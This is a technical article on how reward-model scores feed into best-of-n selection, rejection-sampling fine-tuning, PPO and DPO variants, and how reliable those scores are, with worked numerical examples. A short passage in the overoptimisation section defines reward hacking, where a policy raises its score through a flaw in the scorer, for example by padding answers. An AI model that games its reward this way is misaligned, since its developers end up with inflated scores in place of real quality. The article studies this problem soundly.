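# How reward model scores are used in preference optimisation, and how reliable they remain

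## What a reward model is and which labels it learns from

A reward model is a machine learning model that reads a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for better answers. Training on feedback takes far more judgements than people can give, so developers collect a limited set of judgements, train the reward model to predict them, and then use its scores in place of further judgements. They can use the scores to pick one answer from several samples, to choose which answers go into a training set, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

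The language model that writes the answers, and that the training changes, is the policy. Most methods also keep a frozen copy of it from the start of training, the reference policy, and charge the policy for drifting away from that copy. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write this objective down for a reward that comes from a fixed rule. With a reward model's score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in its place, it reads

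$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(x)}\Big( r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

Most reward models are built from language models. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method, which is to copy the language model, remove the final layers that predict the next word, and add a linear layer that outputs a single number.

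### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimisation

The proxy reward is the score that training or selection pushes up. It stands in for real quality, which developers can rarely measure in bulk. Testing whether a higher proxy reward means higher quality requires a more trusted measure that nobody optimises directly, called the gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers, since measuring human preference accurately at every point would have taken too many labels. They used the gold model to label the proxies' training data, and then used its score to measure the effect of optimising a proxy. A gold reward model has flaws too, and its scores count as the truth only inside the experiment.

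Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, so a plateau would not count. The same paper treats "reward hacking" as a synonym, but that term is more useful when kept for a policy that raises its score through a flaw in the scorer, for instance by padding its answers when the scorer overrates length.

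### Labels on whole answers

A reward model can only be as informative as the labels it is trained on. Outcome labels, the cheapest kind, record a judgement of the whole answer.

For a maths problem the label can be plain right or wrong. An answer checker, a fixed program with nothing learned in it, compares the final answer with the known one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, describe the procedure: sample candidate solutions from a language model, check each final answer, and train on the results. The product is an outcome reward model, or ORM, which gives the whole solution one score. The training loss is cross-entropy:

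$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORM}} = -\big(y\log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\big)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, and $r$ is the score, between 0 and 1. (*Math-Shepherd* prints the formula without the leading minus sign, which a loss to be minimised needs.) A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the solution is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. A well-trained ORM's score therefore approximates the probability that the answer is right.

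The checker tests only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets the same label as a sound one. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that human readers found errors in a substantial share of the correct-answer solutions from a 7-billion-parameter maths model, and that this share grew with the difficulty of the problems.

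The model may not fully reproduce the flaw in its labels, though. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained an ORM on final-answer labels and found that its predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the individual steps than with the labels it had learned from. They caution that this result may be specific to their dataset of grade-school word problems.

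Most requests have no known answer to check against. For these, annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert and colleagues give as

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

This is the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. Training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimising

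$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\mathrm{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\mathrm{chosen}})}\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the chosen and rejected answers score equally, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes neither the probability nor the loss. A Bradley-Terry score of 3.1 therefore means nothing on its own, and comparing scores across prompts is unreliable, whereas a cross-entropy score can be read directly as a probability. The labels are also noisy. Lambert and colleagues report that disagreement among annotators caps accuracy on older preference test sets at between 60 and 70 percent. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can use the same pairs to train the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

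### Step labels from people

An outcome label tells the reward model that a ten-step solution failed, but not where. A step label judges one step, and a model that learns to score each step is a process reward model, or PRM. Its usual loss is the same cross-entropy, added up over the $T$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRM}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(y_t\log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\big)$$

The best-known human-labelled set is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of hard maths problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. They knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, so that they would not favour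 one method. Before the main phase, each annotator had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 percent of the time on a 30-question screening test.

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed annotators "convincing wrong-answer" solutions rather than a random sample. The current PRM rated these solutions highly even though their final answers were wrong. Lightman and colleagues chose them because the PRM must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. As a result, only 14 percent of the labelled solutions end in a right answer, while 73 percent of the steps are correct.

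Labelling in the main phase stopped at the first wrong step. This keeps the cost down, and it also avoids having to decide whether step 7 is "correct" when it follows properly from a false step 6. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids the same problem by recording only the position of the first error. In earlier and much smaller work (1,560 solutions), Uesato and colleagues also asked annotators for the first major mistake, but then marked every step after it as incorrect. Their score therefore reflects whether everything so far is correct, which is slightly different from whether the current step is correct.

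They count a step as a major mistake if its content is false or if the right answer can't be reached without undoing it. So even a human label can depend partly on what could follow the step.

### Step labels from rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, so most later work replaces them with an estimate that needs only the known final answer. To label step $t$, a language model called the completer receives the solution up to and including that step and finishes it $N$ separate times. Each continuation is called a rollout. If $M$ rollouts reach the right answer, the soft label is $M/N$, and the hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeded and 0 otherwise. With 3 successes out of 8, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

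Doing this for every step takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier system, OmegaPRM, reduces the work by using binary search to find the first error. The search tests the middle step, then the middle of whichever half must contain the error, and so on. A 16-step solution takes about 4 tests instead of 16.

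Wang and colleagues checked hard labels against 160 steps they had labelled by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and $N=4$, the labels were 86 percent accurate. Accuracy then fell as $N$ grew, which they attributed to false positives. This explanation is plausible. If the completer reaches the right answer from a wrong step one time in ten, the step will be labelled correct 34 percent of the time with four rollouts, 57 percent with eight, and nearly always with enough rollouts.

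Soft labels get closer to their target as $N$ grows, but they are imprecise at practical sample sizes. If the true chance of success is 0.5 and $N=8$, the label is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 nearly 30% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the result as $M$ successes in $N$ trials, and warns that training on the ratio $M/N$ alone can lead the model to fit the sampling noise.

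More rollouts would remove the noise, but the estimate would still measure the chance that a particular completer reaches the right answer from a given step, not whether the step is correct. A strong completer may ignore a wrong step and still finish correctly, while a weak one may fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is hard. *SCAN* (2025) makes this point directly: the same step can get a different label when the completer changes. Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts future success a value model, whereas a PRM in the strict sense judges the step already written. In practice, papers use "PRM" for both, so readers have to check the labels to know which is meant.

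Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the source of the labels matters. They trained PRMs on rollout labels, on labels from a large language model prompted to check each step, and on PRM800K, then tested them with best-of-8 and ProcessBench. In best-of-8, the PRM picks one of eight sampled solutions and an answer checker grades the pick. In ProcessBench, the PRM has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none, and the F1 score combines its accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions.

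| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The order of the label sources reverses between the two tests. Rollout labels do best on best-of-8, which tests final answers, and worst on ProcessBench, which tests finding errors. This is what one would expect if they teach a reward model to forecast the final answer. The best-of-8 results are weak evidence, because the three scores lie within a point of each other and are all below majority voting (66.2). The ProcessBench gaps are far larger, but only the rollout and judge labels can be compared cleanly, because they cover the same solutions. PRM800K has different solutions from a different generator, so its lead may not come from the human labels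 alone.

Combining labels from rollouts and a judge helps. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the two agreed on the location of the error, about 40 percent of the data, and the PRM they trained on these did as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels alone. Keeping correctness and chance of success separate may also help. Pan and colleagues cite work in which a reward model with one output for each did better than the chance-of-success output alone.

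### Reward models that write out a judgement

The reward models described so far return only a number. A language model that writes a critique of an answer before giving its verdict is also a reward model if its verdicts are used for selection or training. Pan and colleagues call these models critique-based and class them as a type of generative reward model. The critique lets a person see why an answer scored badly. Sampling several critiques and taking a majority vote gives a steadier verdict but uses more compute. Pan and colleagues report that critique-based models also tend to perform better on unfamiliar data. However, language models have known biases as judges, such as favouring their own output or the answer in a particular position.

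### From step scores to one score

A PRM returns a list of numbers for each solution, so to compare two solutions we have to turn each list into a single number. The formula for doing this is called the aggregation rule, and the choice of rule can change which solution scores higher.

Take an invented case with four solutions to the same problem. The PRM has already scored their steps:

| Solution | Step scores | Final answer |
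|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | right |
| B | 0.95, 0.4, 0.95 | right by luck |
| C | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | wrong |
| D | 0.97 five times, then 0.6 | wrong |

An answer checker would pass A and B and fail C and D. Here is what the common rules make of the step scores:

| Aggregation rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: the lowest step score | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | A |
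| Product: all step scores multiplied | 0.729 | 0.361 | 0.144 | 0.515 | A |
| Sum: all step scores added | 2.70 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 5.45 | D |
| Mean: the sum divided by the number of steps | 0.900 | 0.767 | 0.633 | 0.908 | D |
| Last step: the final step's score only | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.60 | B |

D has the highest sum mostly because it is long. Any six-step solution that averages more than 0.45 a step would beat A. The mean removes this advantage, but a solution with five good steps can still score well despite a doubtful one. The minimum scores a solution by its worst step, which suits mathematics, where one error can invalidate a proof. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) keeps the minimum for that reason, even though the mean scored slightly better in its tests.

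Lightman and colleagues chose the product of the step scores, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. This interpretation holds if each score is the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier ones are. Every extra step scored below 1 lowers the product, so a faultless twelve-step solution with 0.97 on every step gets 0.694 and ranks below A. In their experiments, the choice between the product and the minimum made little difference. When selecting from 1,860 solutions per problem, they solved 78.2 percent of problems using the product and 77.6 percent using the minimum.

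Multiplying makes much less sense for rollout-trained scores. Suppose A's three scores of 0.9 are each the chance of final success. Their product, 0.729, counts the same doubt three times, because the last score already takes in everything before it. As expected from this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last-step rule did better for rollout-trained PRMs, while the product and minimum did better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had reported the same pattern for the last-step rule a year earlier. In the example, the last-step rule picks B, which is fine unless someone wants the reasoning as well as the answer.

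Scoring a solution by its lowest step score sometimes gives the same result as scoring it by its last step. In several open PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. For those solutions, the PRM works much like an ORM.

Zheng (*StrictPRMBench*, 2026) isolated the effect of the rule by holding the solutions and the scoring model fixed. He compared the product with the geometric mean, which corrects the product for length (0.900 for A and 0.895 for D, so A wins narrowly). He added to each pool of 32 solutions a copy of one solution with a single step deleted, and recorded whether the winner changed. This is a fair test of the product because deleting any step that scores below 1 raises the product if the other scores don't change. For example, deleting A's second step raises its product from 0.729 to 0.81 but leaves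 its geometric mean at 0.9. The winner changed more often under the product in all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two maths benchmarks, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For the Qwen PRM that Zhang and colleagues released, the gap was only one or two points and narrowly missed statistical significance.

On the unedited pools, the product and the geometric mean of the Qwen PRM's scores picked different solutions for 216 of 500 MATH problems. Across all 500, the product's picks had the right answer on 372 and the geometric mean's on 369. Both picks were right in 149 of the 216 cases where they differed, so grading only final answers would have missed most of the disagreement.

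## How scores become selected outputs, training examples and preference pairs

### Best-of-n

The simplest way to use scores is to sample several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, as in the previous section's best-of-8 test. With $n$ samples, this is called best-of-n. When developers use it to answer requests, no weights change, so all the extra computation happens at answering time, when each request needs $n$ answers and $n$ scores.

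How much selection helps depends on both the policy and the scorer. Suppose a policy solves a problem one time in five. Eight samples contain at least one right solution 83 percent of the time, so a perfect scorer would raise the success rate to 83 percent. A scorer that ranked at random would leave it at 20 percent, and one that tended to score wrong solutions higher would reduce it. A larger $n$ gives the scorer more right solutions to find, but also more wrong ones that it may score too highly. It also lets selection shift the distribution of outputs further, up to a bound that the next section covers.

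Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the user receives the highest-scoring answer whether the top two scores are 0.91 and 0.90 or 0.9 and 0.2.

### Fine-tuning on the best-scored samples

Developers can also pay for the selection once, during training. For each training prompt the policy samples $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the best one, or every answer above some threshold. The policy then trains on the kept answers as if people had written them, with the ordinary loss for predicting text:

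$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{kept}}\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and developers can repeat it with fresh samples from the improved policy. In the earlier example with four solutions, selecting with an answer checker adds both A and B to the training set. Selecting by the minimum adds only A. Selecting by the sum adds only D, which trains the policy to imitate a wrong solution.

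Discarded samples have no effect on this loss, so the policy gets no signal that C was worse than B. The kept answers all count equally, so a prompt whose best sample scored 0.3 contributes as much as one whose best scored 0.95. A threshold would remove the 0.3 sample, but a single threshold for all prompts would be unreliable because Bradley-Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts.

### Building preference pairs

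A preference pair keeps a rejected sample as well as a chosen one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional method, which samples $n$ answers from the policy, scores them, and marks the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Five samples per prompt is a common choice. The method gives different pairs for the four solutions when the scores differ.

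| Source of the ranking | Pairs | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D | right over wrong every time |
| Minimum of the step scores | A over C | right over wrong |
| Sum of the step scores | D over C | both wrong |

An outcome label can't distinguish A from B or C from D, so it allows four pairs and gives no basis for choosing among them. In two of these pairs, the preferred solution is B, which has a faulty middle step. Training on the pair chosen using the sum teaches the policy to prefer one wrong solution to another. An answer checker would catch this, but only on prompts with a known answer.

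C comes last under every rule in the example, so the rules disagree only about which response is chosen. They would disagree about more if the developer used all the pairs in the ranking. The minimum also ranks D (0.60), which has a wrong answer, above B (0.40), which has a right one. That pair might be acceptable to someone who wants sound reasoning, but not to someone who wants right answers. Pairs that differ in a single step need their own losses, which a later section covers.

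### The score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, each update makes sampled answers that score above a baseline more likely and the others less likely. The difference between an answer's score and the baseline, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common algorithm for this.

The target is the objective from the previous section: the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Its best policy has a closed form, from which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also starts:

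$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

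Putting this expression into the objective for one prompt turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

For a small example, suppose that A, B, C and D are the only possible answers and that the reference policy gives each of them 25 percent. The best policy then has these probabilities:

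| Score and $\beta$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, $\beta = 1$ | 35% | 21% | 17% | 26% |
| Minimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | 95% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| Sum, $\beta = 1$ | 5.6% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 88% |

Adding a constant to all four scores doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels against $Z(x)$. Multiplying all the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. The size of the gaps between scores therefore matters here, whereas best-of-n used only their order. The sum spreads the solutions over a wider range than the minimum does, and at the same $\beta$ the resulting policy puts almost all its probability on D, which the sum scores too high.

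A real policy can produce too many answers to compute $Z(x)$, so developers approximate $\pi^*$ by reinforcement learning. They can also use rejection sampling in the statistical sense, which draws an answer from the reference policy and accepts it with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. With $\beta=0.1$, an answer scoring 0.3 below the maximum is accepted about 5 percent of the time. If $r_{\max}$ is right, the accepted answers follow $\pi^*$ exactly. RSO builds its preference pairs from samples filtered by rejection sampling, and according to *RainbowPO* (2024) this is its only difference from DPO.

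### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the same expression for the score in terms of the best policy, which makes it possible to train on preferences without a reinforcement learning loop.

For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the Bradley-Terry probability is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels in the difference. The quantity that nobody could compute is gone. What remains, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, is

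$$u_\theta = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

and the DPO loss makes the recorded preferences as likely as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(u_\theta)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) calls that term the policy's implicit reward. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, one for each answer under each of the two policies.

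With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one raises $u_\theta$ from 0 to 0.139 and lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.626. Lowering the loss to 0.127 requires $u_\theta=2$. The ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's must then grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If each answer has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), this only requires raising each token's probability by about 5 percent in the chosen answer and lowering it by about 5 percent in the rejected one.

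Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, differentiate the loss to show that an update pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, both with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-u_\theta)$. The push weakens as the policy separates the two answers. The loss depends only on the relative change, so it also decreases when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls more.

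### What the ranking leaves out

Before the first update, the policy and the reference policy are the same model, so both logarithms and $u_\theta$ are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5=\ln 2\approx 0.693$ for every pair. A pair with scores of 0.91 and 0.90 therefore has the same initial loss as a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and the same gradient coefficient, $0.5\beta$.

Human labels can preserve information about the margin, because when many people judge two nearly equal answers, their votes split and the dataset contains the pair in both orders. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a score gap of 0.01 corresponds to a 50.2 percent preference for the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 0.7 to 66.8 percent. Labelling by comparing a reward model's two scores always marks the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so DPO treats a pair with either gap as a certain win. The DPO loss on such a pair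 keeps falling as $u_\theta$ grows, so no finite margin minimises it.

The score margin that a ranking discards indicates how reliable a preference label is, at least for some reward models. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 responses whose quality they inferred from what users wrote next. On a benchmark of answer pairs, the model chose the better answer a little under 80 percent of the time. Accuracy was 87 percent on the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, which made up about half of the total. A ranking therefore treats near-ties as certain wins even though those labels are the most likely to be wrong.

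### Losses that keep the margin

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, require the policy to separate a pair by more when the scores are further apart. They subtract an offset inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(u_\theta-\Delta_r),\qquad \Delta_r=\alpha f\big(\mathrm{score}(y_w)-\mathrm{score}(y_l)\big)$$

Here $f$ is any increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. When $\alpha=0$, the loss is the standard DPO loss. The notation follows *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

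Two other methods set a target for $u_\theta$. Reward distillation minimises the squared error between $u_\theta$ and the score gap $\Delta$, $(u_\theta-\Delta)^2$. Reward-aware preference optimisation, in its usual form, converts both quantities into preference probabilities, $\sigma(u_\theta)$ and $\sigma(\eta\Delta)$, and minimises the KL divergence between them, where $\eta$ scales the scores.

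The next table compares how strongly each loss pushes $u_\theta$ upwards at the start of training, with $\alpha=\eta=1$ and a common factor of $\beta$ omitted. Strengths are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the learning rate can rescale any row.

| Loss | Scores 0.91 and 0.90 | Scores 0.9 and 0.2 | Push ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | never |
| Offset, $f$ = the gap itself | 0.50 | 0.67 | never |
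| Offset, $f$ = logarithm of the gap | 0.01 | 0.41 | never |
| Reward distillation | 0.02 | 1.40 | $u_\theta$ equals the gap |
| Reward-aware preference optimisation | 0.0025 | 0.17 | $u_\theta$ equals the gap |

An offset equal to the score gap increases the effect of clear pairs on training but barely changes the effect of near-ties. Using the logarithm of the gap handles near-ties much better, because the logarithm is strongly negative for tiny gaps and so reduces their effect. Near-ties have almost no effect under the two losses with a target, which also stop changing the policy once it reflects the gap.

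In tests on controlling sentiment and toxicity, Amini and colleagues found that the offset version achieved the best available reward for a given KL divergence more often than DPO did. They also trained on human-rated summaries, using the difference between two ratings to set the offset.

Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, do away with pairs and use the scores of all $K$ candidates for a prompt. Their method first turns the policy's average log-probability per token for each candidate, $s_i$, into a distribution over the candidates:

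$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

It then subtracts the average reward under $p$ from each reward to get $\tilde r_i$, and builds a target distribution

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(s_i+\eta\tilde r_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_j+\eta\tilde r_j)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply both distributions concentrate on high values, and $\eta$ is the step size. Training fits the policy to the target by minimising the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$.

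The target is proportional to $p_i\,e^{\eta r_i/\tau}$. This is again the best policy for the KL-regularised objective, restricted to the sampled candidates, with the current policy as the reference and $\tau/\eta$ as $\beta$. If the four solutions start out equally likely and $\tau/\eta=1$, the target is the $\beta=1$ row of the earlier table: 35, 21, 17 and 26 percent with the minimum, while D gets 88 percent with the sum. A method that uses the whole score is also exposed to all of its errors. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues warn that DDO-RM is more sensitive to badly calibrated scores than a method that needs only their order.

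The evidence from Zhang, Zuo and colleagues is limited so far. They trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, with two candidates per prompt and three random seeds. On held-out pairs, the policy trained with their method ranked the preferred answer higher 56.0 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent after DPO and 50 percent by chance. The DPO runs did not use a reward model, and they say PPO with the same reward model would be a fairer comparison. They also measured only how well the policies rank existing answers, not the quality of the answers the policies write.

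### Which two samples to pair

A developer who stays with plain DPO can still use the scores to choose which samples to pair. Xiao and colleagues tested this on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They drew between 5 and 200 samples per prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, an open reward model, and trained each model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. As the number of samples grew, results got worse for the instruction-tuned Llama and fluctuated or declined for the other three models, one of them after a slight early gain. If higher scores always meant better answers, drawing more samples should have helped, because the chosen answers would have improved.

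To find out why, they varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. For each prompt, they sampled 200 responses and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. They kept seven responses: those with the lowest and highest scores, and those with scores nearest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. These make 21 possible pairs. Training each of the four models on each kind of pair gave 84 policies, which they compared on AlpacaEval 2. This benchmark has 805 requests and uses an automatic judge to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Their main measure was the win rate corrected for answer length.

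In most cases the best pair was $\mu+2\sigma$ over $\mu-2\sigma$, which gave the instruction-tuned Llama a win rate of 48.2 percent, about three points more than the conventional pairs. Pairs with close scores did badly, with $\mu+2\sigma$ over $\mu+\sigma$ reaching only 34.6 percent, but no pairing made a model worse than it was before DPO. When the rejected answer was fixed at $\mu-2\sigma$, a higher-scoring chosen answer generally gave a better policy. So the top of the ranking was still useful at 200 samples, and the problem came from the very lowest-scoring answers.

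Xiao and colleagues recorded the training loss for six kinds of preference pair. The loss was lowest for pairs that preferred the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one, which they read as a sign of overfitting. A likely reason is that the worst of 200 samples is often broken in some obvious way, so the policy can learn to recognise it without learning much about what makes a good answer better than a mediocre one.

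Their remedy uses the highest-scoring of all $n$ samples as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring of 5 random samples as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of 5 as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but with normally distributed scores it lies on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The method still did better than conventional pairs. With 400 samples per prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama reached 49.1 percent with this method and 42.0 percent with conventional pairs. However, an earlier published run with conventional pairs from just 5 samples had reached 48.2 percent, so the gain from using 80 times as many samples was about one point.

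The quality of the chosen answer also matters, apart from its margin over the rejected one. Morimura and colleagues argue that a poor chosen answer does more harm than a good rejected one. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of a poor answer takes probability away from all the better ones, while lowering that of one good answer still leaves many other good answers. Before every pass through the data, their method, filtered DPO, has the policy write a new answer to each prompt and drops the pair if the reward model scores the new answer above the chosen one.

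They tested the filter on dialogue data. A quarter of the responses were originals, which they treated as high quality, and the rest came from the model before DPO. On the helpfulness prompts, GPT-4o preferred the filtered policy's answers to those of the starting model 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for plain DPO. On the harmlessness prompts, the figures were 94.4 and 89.1 percent.

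A filter can only remove errors that its own score detects. If summing the step scores had produced the pair D over C, a filter using the same sum would almost certainly keep the pair, because few new solutions would score above 5.45.

### Offline and online DPO

Xiao and colleagues ran their experiments offline, meaning that they built all the pairs before training started. As the policy changes during training, such pairs resemble its current answers less and less. In online DPO, the current policy generates new answers during training, and a reward model or other judge labels them immediately.

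Peng and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 20,000 prompts and their own reward model, pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest in both cases. The model averaged 58.1 across six benchmarks before DPO, 58.6 after offline DPO and 62.6 after online DPO. Most of the online gain came from AlpacaEval 2 (33.1 to 41.3) and Arena-Hard (55.7 to 63.5), which test open-ended requests. MATH-500 rose by only two points. With ArmoRM in place of their own reward model, online DPO averaged 60.4.

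Peng and colleagues suggest that the offline pairs failed because they no longer matched the changing policy. But the offline version also drew four samples per prompt and the online version eight, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The larger pool probably isn't the whole explanation, because Xiao and colleagues saw no reliable gain from enlarging the pool beyond five samples with the same kind of pair. However, they used different models and didn't test an increase from four to eight.

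### Active and random selection of pairs

Online DPO can generate more pairs than a developer wants to label. *RANDOM IS HARD TO BEAT* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing pairs at random with selecting them actively. The active method first keeps the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, then selects the pairs from those prompts with the largest gap in the policy's implicit reward. A judge labels the selected pairs, and DPO trains the policy on them for 625 steps.

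They measured how often the judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's, and how much average accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks. The figures below are for harmlessness training, averaged over three seeds. DeBERTa is a small, older reward model that they included as a weak judge, Skywork is a strong open reward model, and GPT-5-mini is a prompted language model.

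| Judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
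| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Active selection does not improve win rate over random selection with the two better judges, and it does clearly worse with GPT-5-mini. It is also slower, taking 181 seconds for one cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

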